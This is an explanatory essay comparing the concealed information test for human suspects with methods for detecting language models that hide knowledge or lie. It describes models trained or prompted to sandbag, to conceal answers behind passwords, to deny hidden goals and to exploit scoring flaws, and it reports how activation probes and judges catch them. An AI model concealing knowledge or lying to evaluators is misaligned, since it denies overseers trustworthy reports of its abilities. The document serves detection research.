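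Even a test of only whether the model knows something can go wrong if the correct option stands out from the others. It may be longer, more carefully qualified or more closely related to the question. A text-only baseline checks for this by trying to pick the correct option from the words alone, without the activations of the model under test. On multiple-choice questions that a model had been trained to answer wrongly, Dingeto recovered the correct option from the activations with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.30 from the text alone and 0.25 for guessing. On open questions, where the candidates came from the model's own answers, the accuracy was 0.74 from the activations and 0.68 from the text. The activations clearly added something in the first case, but the wording accounted for most of the result in the second. Dingeto thinks this is because the correct answer to a factual question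 also tends to look the most relevant.

Even a small advantage from wording can produce many more false positives in a long exam. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random has about a 0.07 per cent chance of getting at least 40 right. If the wording raises its chance on each question from 25 to 30 per cent, that probability rises to about 2 per cent. When calculating the false positive rate, a tester should therefore replace 1/k with the text-only accuracy or the accuracy measured on questions the model does not know, whichever is higher.

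### Planting a fact chosen at random

A tester who can add text to the training data does not have to look for matching controls. The tester can list equally good facts, plant one chosen at random, and keep the rest as controls. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed this method in *The Secret Sharer* to test whether language models memorise private information. They call a planted item a canary.

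In one experiment the canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the nine digits drawn at random. The researchers added it to a collection of financial news articles, trained a small model on the collection, and then calculated how probable the model found the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The planted number came first, and the next eight were all slight variations on it. To express such results on one scale, Carlini and colleagues defined

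exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

where N is the number of possible canaries and rank is the planted one's place in the list, with 1 for the most probable. Exposure rises by one each time the rank halves. Here it reached its maximum of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30.

If a model never saw the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least m is at most 1 in 2^m. An exposure of at least 10 would occur by luck about once in a thousand tests. This is in effect a concealed information test with one question and a billion alternatives, in which the model's probability for each sentence replaces the bodily response. The test can also detect knowledge that does not show in ordinary use. For example, after the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2.

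Carlini and colleagues also applied the method to Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They planted phrases of randomly chosen words in its training data, some once and others up to 10,000 times. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that for large commercial models, membership tests without a random draw have no known false positive rate. This rate is the probability that the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would require retraining the model, probably many times, on data that outsiders have never seen. Testers therefore usually compare the disputed text with other texts that the model cannot have read, and Zhang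 and colleagues explain why these make poor controls.

Articles published after the model's training data was collected are a common choice of control. They mention later events and cover different topics, so they may be less predictable to a model than older articles, even if it was trained on neither. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes how this flaw undermined WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's cut-off date. Other researchers found they could easily tell the two groups apart by cues such as dates. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces the difference, but it limits the test to a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier.

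Unpublished drafts of the same article avoid the problem of dates, but they tend to be less polished than the final version. Publication can also affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in a passage from the first book, because so many other people have written about Harry Potter. Choosing the key item at random is therefore not enough if the choice becomes public knowledge.

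If the planted item is drawn at random and does not influence any other text, and a hit means that it ranks in the top r of N candidates, the false positive rate is at most r/N. Whatever the model's preferences, at most r candidates can occupy those places, and a random draw picks one of them with probability at most r/N. With five accessories and only the top place counting as a hit, the limit is the familiar one in five. The police examiner has to assume that the watch is no more striking than the brooch, but this limit holds even if some candidates are far more striking than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could hide a random identifier in the code of each page, where web crawlers would collect it but readers would not see it and pass it on.

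*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to several planted items and arrived at the same binomial formula as the human test. Its aim was to catch models that had trained on a public benchmark's questions. Before releasing the benchmark, its makers would add questions containing a distinctive phrase, such as an instruction to trust one's intuition, and mark a randomly drawn option as correct. A model that trained on them would learn to choose that option whenever the phrase appeared. With B such phrases and K options, the number of matches in a model that had not trained on the benchmark follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a probability of 1/K.

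Cheng and colleagues tried this on five open models, using eight phrases with ten options for each. Before training on the benchmark, no model matched more than one phrase. After training, four matched all eight and the fifth matched seven. A clean model would match seven or more less than once in a million tests. When the test used a single phrase, two of the five clean models matched it by chance, so a tester relying on it would have wrongly accused both.

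Drawing a separate option for each phrase also deals with correlated errors. Some models choose the same option whenever they are unsure. If the makers had marked option A for every phrase, a clean model that defaults to A would match all eight. With eight independent draws, that model has the same one-in-ten chance on each phrase as any other clean model.

### Making sure the model learns the planted fact

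Random planting controls false positives, but a model can be trained on a planted fact without learning it. In the *Hubble* project, Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, invented biographies and exam questions into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the texts with zero copies served as controls. For the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, standard membership tests could hardly detect texts that had appeared once, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 0.99 to 1 for texts that had appeared 64 times. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, smaller models had forgotten them by the end.

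How a fact appears in the training data can matter more than how often it appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite emails, some of which ended with a random four-digit code. The model always had to include the code in the rewrite. When the original email showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not later recall it from an email without it, even after many repetitions. When the original hid the code, the model had to produce it from memory and could learn to recall it reliably. A tester who plants a fact should therefore put it where the model has to predict it, and leave it out of the prompt when testing. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recommend putting a different code in the prompt, since a model that repeats the new code is only copying.

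Planted items can also affect one another. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, codes that appeared twice had an exposure well above chance when the training data also contained other codes with up to 64 copies. When every code appeared only twice, exposure was at chance. Wei and colleagues found little interference, but they tested whether inserted books affected the learning of biographies or exam questions, whereas the codes all had the same format and belonged to the same task.

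The limit on false positives still holds despite such interference, because each code is still drawn independently at random. But the interference makes a negative result hard to interpret, because a model that shows no trace of a code planted twice may still have learned a real secret that appeared twice among many similar ones.

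## Measuring the response to each item

Even with good control items, an examiner needs a response that distinguishes recognised details from unrecognised ones despite measurement noise. Skin conductance changes so slowly that an examiner can go through a set of items only a few times. The P300 brain wave is over in about a second, so an examiner can show each item dozens of times in one session. Researchers have been developing a version of the concealed information test based on the P300 since the late 1980s.

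### The P300 test, step by step

A stimulus produces a P300 when it is both rare and meaningful. *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) gives the usual proportions: the key item makes up about 15 per cent of the items shown, the controls about 70 per cent, and a target item the remaining 15 per cent. The watch is rare and meaningful to the thief because he recognises it as the one stolen item among other accessories, while an uninformed person sees it as another accessory, no rarer than the rest.

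The examinee presses one button for the target and another for everything else. Anyone who stops reading the words will miss targets, and examiners discard the results of people who miss them. The key item and the controls share a button, so a difference between the responses to them cannot come from pressing different buttons.

In one of the first experiments, Rosenfeld's group had students pretend to steal one of ten objects from a lunch box and then watch the names of objects appear about every three seconds. The stolen object produced a P300 in nine of the ten students. The experiment included no uninformed participants, so it could not measure false positives.

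*Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version that closely resembles the stolen watch example. The 60 participants reached into five boxes and identified a ring, a bracelet, a necklace, earrings and a watch by touch. Half of them also stole from one of the boxes. All 60 then read 372 short sentences of the form "Did you steal a watch?", with "banknote" as the target, while scalp electrodes recorded the voltage for 1.5 seconds after each item appeared.

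A single recording is too noisy to use, because the brain is doing many other things at the same time. That other activity has no fixed relation to the moment the word appears, so it tends to cancel out when the researcher averages many recordings of the same item. If the noise in one recording has a standard deviation of s, the noise in the average of n recordings has a standard deviation of

s / √n

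Kim and colleagues kept 46 recordings for each kind of item, which reduces the noise by a factor of nearly seven. They measured the P300 as the distance from the wave's highest point to the lowest point after it. Rosenfeld reports that this measure is 25 to 35 per cent more accurate than the height of the peak above the starting level.

Among the thieves, the average P300 was 11.2 microvolts for the target, 8.2 for the stolen item and 5.8 for the controls. Among the innocent participants it was 12.3 for the target and 6.1 for both the key item and the controls.

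These group averages do not show whether one suspect recognised the watch. People also differ in the size of their P300, so the examiner compares key and control responses within one person. The standard method is resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer draws 46 of the person's key-item recordings at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the control recordings, averages each set, and notes which average has the larger P300. After 1,000 repetitions, the share in which the key item had the larger P300 indicates whether the difference is consistent or depends on a few unusual recordings.

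Rosenfeld usually flags a person when the key item is ahead in at least 90 per cent of the repetitions. For uninformed people, this share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, so the rule should flag roughly one in ten of them. Kim and colleagues used a stricter rule, equivalent to about 95 per cent, which flagged one of the 30 innocent participants but only 15 of the 30 thieves. They attribute the poor detection to every participant having handled all five accessories, which made the controls familiar too. An examiner who uses resampling should therefore choose controls that the suspect has no particular reason to remember. A neural network trained on other participants' recordings found 23 of the 30 thieves, also with one false positive.

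### Farwell and Donchin's experiment of 1991

Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin, then at the University of Illinois, ran the best-known P300 experiment. Twenty students each acted out one of two espionage scenarios and then took two tests, one on their own scenario and one on the other, so each student served as both an informed and an uninformed subject. Each test had six key items, with one target and four controls for each.

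Farwell and Donchin did not ask whether the key items produced a larger wave than the controls. They asked which wave the key items resembled. In each repetition they correlated the average wave for the key items with the wave for the targets, which everyone recognises, and with the wave for the controls. If the match with the targets was closer in at least 90 per cent of the repetitions, they classified the person as informed. When neither match was clear enough, they left the case undecided. A second, smaller experiment tested four people on minor offences they had really committed, such as under-age drinking, and on one another's offences. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, list the results:

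| Test | Correct | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own espionage scenario | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| The other scenario | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Own real offence | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else's real offence | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The test made no errors in its 42 decisions, but Rosenfeld points out that the students had rehearsed the details to perfection. The four real offenders had gone over the details of their offences with parents, university administrators and campus security. The test may therefore have detected well-rehearsed facts, which are easier to recognise than something a thief glimpsed once. One of Rosenfeld's own early studies had a similar flaw, because participants ticked their past misdeeds on a list before the test. When Johnson and Rosenfeld tested students on a single misdeed, cheating in exams, and gave them the list only afterwards, the test classified about 87 per cent correctly.

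### How the bodily measures compare

Researchers compare measures by their effect size, d, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, d converts directly into an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Meijer, Klein Selle and colleagues, in *Memory detection with the Concealed Information Test*, a meta-analysis published in 2014, pooled laboratory experiments on four measures. The last column of the table applies the formula to their results.

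| Measure | Effect size | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P300 | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The P300 outperformed skin conductance only in experiments on personal details, such as the participant's own name, and not in mock-crime experiments, which are closer to police work. In 2012 Ben-Shakhar, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had given larger figures from an earlier version, including 2.55 for the P300. He noted that 80 per cent of the P300 studies in that version came from Rosenfeld's laboratory. The P300 figure therefore partly reflects how well one experienced group runs the test.

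A later meta-analysis suggests that the P300 has a smaller lead, if any. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300*, pooled 54 sets of results available by the end of 2024 and found an average effect of 1.59, close to the older figure for skin conductance. The results varied widely. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, ran from 0.31 to 2.87, equivalent to an AUROC between 0.59, not much better than guessing, and 0.98.

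Two features of these studies may make the test look more accurate than it is. Most had only 10 to 20 informed participants, and many had no uninformed participants at all. Researchers then simulate the missing group by drawing one random number for each item and treating one of the numbers as the response to the key item. This assumes that the controls match the key item perfectly, but a real innocent person might find a gun more striking than an umbrella. Knappe and colleagues also left out studies with perfect hit rates, which has the opposite effect. *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) describes an experiment with a perfect result, in which the test correctly separated 12 people who saw details of their own everyday activities from 12 who saw only irrelevant items.

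### Brain fingerprinting

Farwell later developed the 1991 method commercially as "brain fingerprinting". The commercial version also analyses a negative wave that follows the P300, and its targets are details of the crime that the examiner has disclosed to the suspect. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports 76 tests with no errors and no undecided cases. Some tested for the specialist knowledge of FBI agents or bomb-disposal experts. Others concerned real crimes, and some of those examinees stood to win $100,000 if they beat the test. *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information* (Farwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) reports no errors in tests of another 30 people. The simpler method, which checks whether the key item produced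 a larger wave than the controls, was wrong 20 per cent of the time on the same recordings.

Farwell and colleagues conclude from such results that their methods have an error rate below 1 per cent, but there are too few results to show that. Even with a true error rate of 4 per cent, a run of 76 correct results would occur about one time in twenty.

Donchin, who had designed the original test with Farwell, co-wrote the 2012 comment, which called Farwell's review of this work misleading. Meijer and colleagues found that the review counted some participants twice and relied largely on conference abstracts. Only three sets of results, covering 30 people, had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, although the field studies appeared in full a few months later. Farwell had also proposed 20 standards for a proper test and used them to explain why other laboratories had higher error rates. The critics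 replied that the 1991 experiment violated at least three of them. In *Brain fingerprinting*, Farwell and Richardson (2013) answered that the critics had cited no data that contradicted their hypotheses.

Such data came from New Zealand in *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues, 2022). The researchers leased the equipment from Farwell's company, and Farwell trained and certified the testers. They built each test from a memorable event in one participant's life and also gave it to others who knew nothing about the event. Each test had six key items, six targets and 24 controls, and every item appeared at least 20 times. Among 28 students, the test correctly identified all nine who were informed and 18 of the 19 who were not. It wrongly classified the remaining student as informed, with a stated probability of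 95.3 per cent.

The second group were men on parole for serious crimes. Of the 12 who finished, the test classified eight correctly and one wrongly, and left three undecided. Three others dropped out because they could not stop blinking, which interferes with the recording. Across both groups, the test flagged two of the 26 uninformed people for whom it reached a decision, or about 8 per cent. Brain fingerprinting is therefore a reasonably good P300 test, but its developer overstates its accuracy.

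### Measuring recognition in a language model

Decades of experiments have established where on the scalp the P300 is largest and roughly when it occurs, so an examiner knows where to look before the test. But nobody knows in advance where recognition will show up among the thousands of activations in each layer of a language model. Dingeto therefore locates it using questions that the model is known to be able to answer. These serve much the same purpose as Farwell and Donchin's targets, because they show what the subject's response to a recognised item looks like.

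Take a set of N such questions, each with k options. For question q, let x_q,c be the list of activations at the last token of the correct option, and x_q,j the list for option j. The item-contrast direction, which is the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones, is then

w = (1/N) Σ_q [ x_q,c − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠c} x_q,j ]

Subtracting within a question removes the effect of anything its options share, such as their subject, just as comparing within a person removes individual differences in P300 size.

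On a new question, the tester uses w to calculate a recognition score, r_j, for each option. The divergence score, D, is the highest r_j minus the r_j of the model's answer. Suppose the four options score 0.2, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model answers with the first. The second option has the highest score, so it is the recognised one, and D is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. For a model that may be concealing something, Dingeto fits the direction on a copy saved before the suspect training.

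Repeating a question is necessary with the P300 but adds nothing here, because the same model produces practically the same activations from the same input. The result depends on where the tester reads the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition reached 0.85 at layer 24 but was close to the level for unknown questions near the input and the output. Reading an option's first token instead of its last lowered recognition to 0.53. In some models, a few activations are so large that they dominate the sum, and the tester has to rescale each activation by its usual spread. In Gemma 3, rescaling raised recognition from 0.389 to 0.735.

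Finding the direction takes little data. Ten known questions were enough to reach 0.82 on Gemma 2, and 160 did no better. A direction fitted on a general-knowledge exam also identified the right answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with an accuracy of 0.80, so a tester can calibrate the test on harmless questions and then apply it to dangerous ones.

In the eight models prompted to conceal what they knew, recognition ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, and was at least 0.40 higher in each model than on unknown questions. Recognition was also high in models that other researchers had built to conceal knowledge, reaching 0.93 in a password-locked model and 0.90 in one altered by circuit-breaking.

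### The two-option trap

In the human test, the examinee presses the same button for the key item and its controls, so the outward response cannot distinguish them. But a model answering a multiple-choice question responds differently to the option it chooses, and a probe can pick up that difference without measuring recognition.

Suppose a question has two options and a prompt tells the model to give the wrong one. Whenever the model is about to answer "A", the correct answer is "B", and vice versa. A probe that detects the coming answer and picks the other option will nearly always be right, without detecting what the model believes. One of Dingeto's probes reached its misleading score of 0.985 this way.

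Dingeto guards against this with two changes. The first is to use more than two options. With four, knowing that the model is about to give the false answer "B" still leaves three candidates, so a random guess among them is right only a third of the time. The second is to fit the direction on questions that the model answers honestly and test it on questions where the model conceals. A probe fitted on honest answers could learn to detect either the right option or the chosen one, because they are the same. If it had learned to detect the chosen option, it would pick the wrong one when the model conceals. Unlike the two-option probe, the item-contrast direction passed this check, and it did not pick out the false answer in any of the eight models.

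### Telling hiding from ignorance

Dingeto also tested whether D can tell a wrong answer that hides knowledge from one that reflects ignorance. The table gives AUROCs for three versions of Gemma 2 9B. The "wording" detector uses only the text of the options, and the "behaviour" detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

| Model | D | Wording | Behaviour | D and behaviour |
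|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger phrase | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The first row used a different exam, and its D used a single layer instead of several, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, D clearly outperforms the wording but outperforms behaviour only slightly or not at all. The password-locked and circuit-broken models give their wrong answers with low confidence, which an observer can detect without access to the activations.

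A model that lies confidently is harder to catch from its behaviour. Dingeto sorted the wrong answers of a prompted Gemma 2 by how confident the model was in them. As confidence rose, the AUROC of the behavioural detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while D's stayed near 0.95. These figures come from one model and measure how well each method tells concealment from honest answers, which is easier than telling it from ignorance. Still, they suggest that reading the activations helps most when behavioural detection is weak.

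For questions without a list of options, Dingeto samples answers from the model and uses them as the candidates. D works poorly here because the list nearly always contains something the model recognises. Dingeto instead uses the highest recognition score, max r_j, reasoning that a model that knows the answer will recognise one candidate strongly. On a model trained to conceal answers to trivia questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.776.

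### Using the measured baseline

An AUROC of 0.718 for a single question is not enough to accuse a model of hiding knowledge, but a tester can combine the results of many questions. Suppose an exam has ten questions with four options each, and a question counts as a hit when the option the model recognises is the correct one. The tester concludes that the model knows the subject if there are at least seven hits. If the questions are independent, the binomial formula used for human suspects gives the following results.

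| Chance of a hit on each question | Where the figure comes from | Share of models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Guessing among four options | 0.35% |
| 0.30 | Typical result on unknown questions | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | Highest result on unknown questions | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | Lowest result on known questions | 65% |
| 0.85 | Gemma 2 on known questions | 95% |

A tester who assumes pure guessing would expect to flag about one ignorant model in 285. At the typical measured baseline of 0.30, the test would flag about one in 94, three times as many. It would detect 95 per cent of models that know the subject as well as Gemma 2 does, but only 65 per cent of those at the bottom of the range.

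The baseline may exceed 0.25 partly because the correct option is often better worded and partly because the model has some real knowledge. A model can have a vague idea of an answer and still get the question wrong, and the question then counts as unknown.

The baseline is also an estimate. Dingeto measured it at 0.35 on one set of hazardous-knowledge questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.41. The ten-question test would flag 0.7 per cent of ignorant models if the true baseline were 0.28, and 6.3 per cent if it were 0.41. A tester who wants to promise a false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore needs either a large set of unknown questions to measure the baseline or a higher cut-off.

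The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because all ten readings use the same direction. If that direction partly tracks the length of an option, for example, the errors will be correlated across the exam.

### When the model shows no recognition

Developers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning, hope that recognition will fall to the baseline, the level for questions whose answers the model never knew. Dingeto applied an unlearning method called RMU to Gemma 2, and recognition on the targeted questions fell from 0.85 to 0.39. The baseline was 0.35, and the confidence intervals for 0.39 and 0.35 overlapped.

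A low reading could also mean that the measurement has stopped working, so it helps to check subjects that the developer did not target. When Dingeto removed only knowledge of cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 0.34, while it fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. The readout therefore still worked, although the unlearning did some damage to neighbouring subjects.

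The result also held, though less clearly, for models that other researchers had put through unlearning. On biology questions, recognition in a Qwen model fell from 0.85 to 0.36 with RMU and 0.38 with a second method, NPO. In a Zephyr model, it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 and 0.51, so some recognition remained. These models had also lost knowledge that the unlearning was meant to preserve.

Dingeto takes a fall to the baseline as evidence that the knowledge has gone. But RMU deliberately disturbs the activations that the dangerous subject produces, and the readout measures those same activations. A low reading may therefore show that the activations are scrambled while the information survives in the model's weights. Earlier research cited by Dingeto found that light further training can restore much of what unlearning seemed to remove. The result for NPO on the Qwen model somewhat weakens this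 objection, because NPO does not target the activations directly. A developer would still do well to try retraining the model before declaring the knowledge erased.

A low reading also does not show whether the knowledge was erased or the model never had it. Finding out requires a copy of the model saved before the unlearning, which an outside auditor may not have. The results come from a single author, who trained several of the test models only once, so another training run might give different figures. They apply only to models that nobody has trained to evade the readout.

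## Validating the test on people and models whose knowledge is established

A test's accuracy is much harder to measure in a police investigation, where nobody may know for certain who the thief was, than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which participants stole the earrings. By 2012, Ben-Shakhar could find only two published field studies of the concealed information test, both based on Israeli police cases. In the first, which measured only skin conductance, the test flagged 2 per cent of innocent suspects and missed 42 per cent of guilty ones. In the second, which also measured breathing, it flagged 5 per cent of the innocent and missed 20 per cent of the guilty. Laboratory experiments average about 4 per cent false positives and 17 per cent misses, so the test cleared innocent people about as well in the field but caught fewer of the guilty, especially in the first study.

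The way the police used the test explains at least part of this. They asked each suspect only about two questions on average, and as the earlier calculation showed, a test this short has to miss many guilty people to keep false positives low. They also ran the test straight after a comparison question test, when repetition had probably weakened the suspects' reactions.

The higher stakes are a less likely cause, because the effect on skin conductance was larger in experiments that gave participants an incentive or an instruction to avoid detection, at 1.89 standard deviations compared with 1.45 in experiments that did not. Memory may matter more, because an experimenter makes sure that a mock thief notices the stolen object, while a real thief may be in a hurry and face the test weeks later.

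A field study also has to establish who was guilty, and relying on confessions can badly distort the figures because confessions tend to follow the test's result. Suppose examiners test 100 thieves and flag 60. Investigators press the 60 hard, and 30 confess. They mostly leave the other 40 alone, and two confess. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases has 32 thieves, of whom the test caught 30, and reports a sensitivity of 94 per cent when the true figure is 60 per cent. False positives can disappear from the figures in the same way. Somebody else's confession often clears an innocent suspect, but the police have less reason to look for anybody else once the test has flagged a suspect.

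### When a false statement is a lie

To validate a test on language models, researchers need cases in which a model is known to deny something it believes, the equivalent of a known thief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has enough such cases, because most apparent lies by models have other plausible explanations.

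Deception can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator without any idea of what the predator will think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues consider this model closer to the opossum, since it has probably learned a response to a name and is not trying to make Alice believe anything.

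Another is role-play. In one widely used honesty benchmark, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. It describes a security incident, and then the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher. It is unclear whether anyone is deceived here, since a character's lie in a story does not deceive the reader.

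The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Alibaba's Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. When it was playing characters from the honesty benchmark, asking it to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify as Gemini again. Gemini may therefore be sincere when it says "I am Qwen" after being told that it is Qwen, and a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement may be right.

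These explanations matter more for some tests than others. A recognition test on an exam only has to show that the model represents the correct answer, so it can work on a model that conceals by reflex. Dingeto's password-locked model probably conceals this way, and the readout still worked on it. But if the suspected secret is a goal, the researcher first has to show that the model knows it has the goal, and a model acting only by reflex has no such knowledge to detect.

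Training a model to hold a belief does not guarantee that it will. Ordinary further training rewards what a model says, and a model can learn to say something without believing it. Researchers have also trained models on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, but this only sometimes implants the belief. Checking whether it worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief, and researchers have less behaviour to check if the model has been trained to hide the belief well.

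The clearest evidence that a model is concealing knowledge comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning states the truth and an intention to hide it, few would dispute labeling the answer a lie. But a researcher who relies on this evidence alone will label a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, so a detector that responds only to written plans would look perfect.

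### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set out to build better test cases at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They first reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. One earlier model, trained to secretly assume the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23 per cent of new situations.

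Their own 13 organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, nearly all trained into two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One organism fabricates academic citations when asked about AI safety. Another does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages, and two secretly assume the user's gender. To make each organism, the researchers gave the model instructions describing the behaviour and collected its answers to about 2,000 questions. A second model made small edits to the answers, and the researchers discarded those whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the instructions.

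Because this training included the written reasoning, a model might have learned to recite the belief without using it. Cooney and colleagues tested some organisms on tasks that needed the belief but did not mention it. Translating "I was very pleased" into French, for example, requires choosing a masculine or feminine ending. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60 per cent of such tasks in the older Qwen version and 78 per cent in the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems, including disguised ones. A model that fully held the belief could still complete some of these tasks without using it, so the target was below 100 per cent.

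The researchers then questioned each organism about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it did not have. A gender organism lies when it denies knowing whether the user is a woman, but tells the truth when it denies knowing the user's hair colour. The gender question works like a key item and the hair colour question like a control.

The researchers tested whether four detectors could tell the lies from the honest answers. A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, reads the model's activations over its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them at the model's "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The fourth detector uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. For comparison, the researchers also tested all four on lies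 about trivia that models told because a prompt instructed or pressured them to.

The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not judge the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
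|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs fell less than the balanced accuracies. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

Only the Did-You-Lie probe seems to have failed because the model was trained to lie rather than prompted to. Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the original instructions about the user's gender, and the probe scored 0.85 on these prompted lies. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did no better than chance on them either, so their problem was the kind of lie, as it was for the detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained.

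The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected these lies for being recognisable from the models' reasoning, which is what the judge reads. This circularity is hard to avoid because showing that a model is lying requires showing that it believes the opposite, and any method that can do this is already a kind of lie detector. The test cases therefore include only lies that at least one method can catch. Field studies based on confessions similarly leave out the thieves who never confess. Nobody knows whether lies that one method can catch are also easier for other methods to catch. If they are, even the low scores in the table are too favourable.

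Answer keys can be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues checked a well-known exam on hazardous knowledge with a model trained not to refuse such questions. The model flagged the marked answer as wrong for 20 per cent of the questions, and flagged another 10 per cent as ambiguous or lacking a correct option. Spot checks by hand suggested a similar error rate. A model that answers correctly when the key is wrong would appear to be sandbagging, so a tester should check the key before using an exam as ground truth.

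### Admissions by a model with nothing to hide

It is risky to verify a hidden goal simply by asking the model and trusting an admission, because some models, like some people, confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues put yes-or-no questions about hidden goals to an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to have one. It made false admissions on 4 of 22 general questions, 3 of 11 about sandbagging, and 7 or 8 of 40 in each of four sets about particular behaviours. The rates ranged from 17.5 to 27 per cent.

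The answers were also inconsistent. The model said it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective". A version trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers denied doing so, but said it had a plan to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

Newer models made far fewer false admissions. The two Qwen models on which Cooney and colleagues built their organisms made at most one in each set of 40, and three other open models made none on the sandbagging questions. But many earlier organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. An admission from one of them is weak evidence that its training worked, since the original model might have admitted the same thing.

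### The same denial from a guilty and an innocent model

The best way to test a lie detector is to compare two suspects who give the same answer to the same question when only one of them is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues came close to this in October 2026. They asked two model organisms built on the same Qwen model about a hidden goal that only one of them had, and both denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lies from the honest denials.

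Their probe distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. The probe is a small neural network that reads six layers of the model across all of the last question and answer. Its training examples were mostly statements that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the same transcript, so it had to generalise to lies that could not be detected from the text alone.

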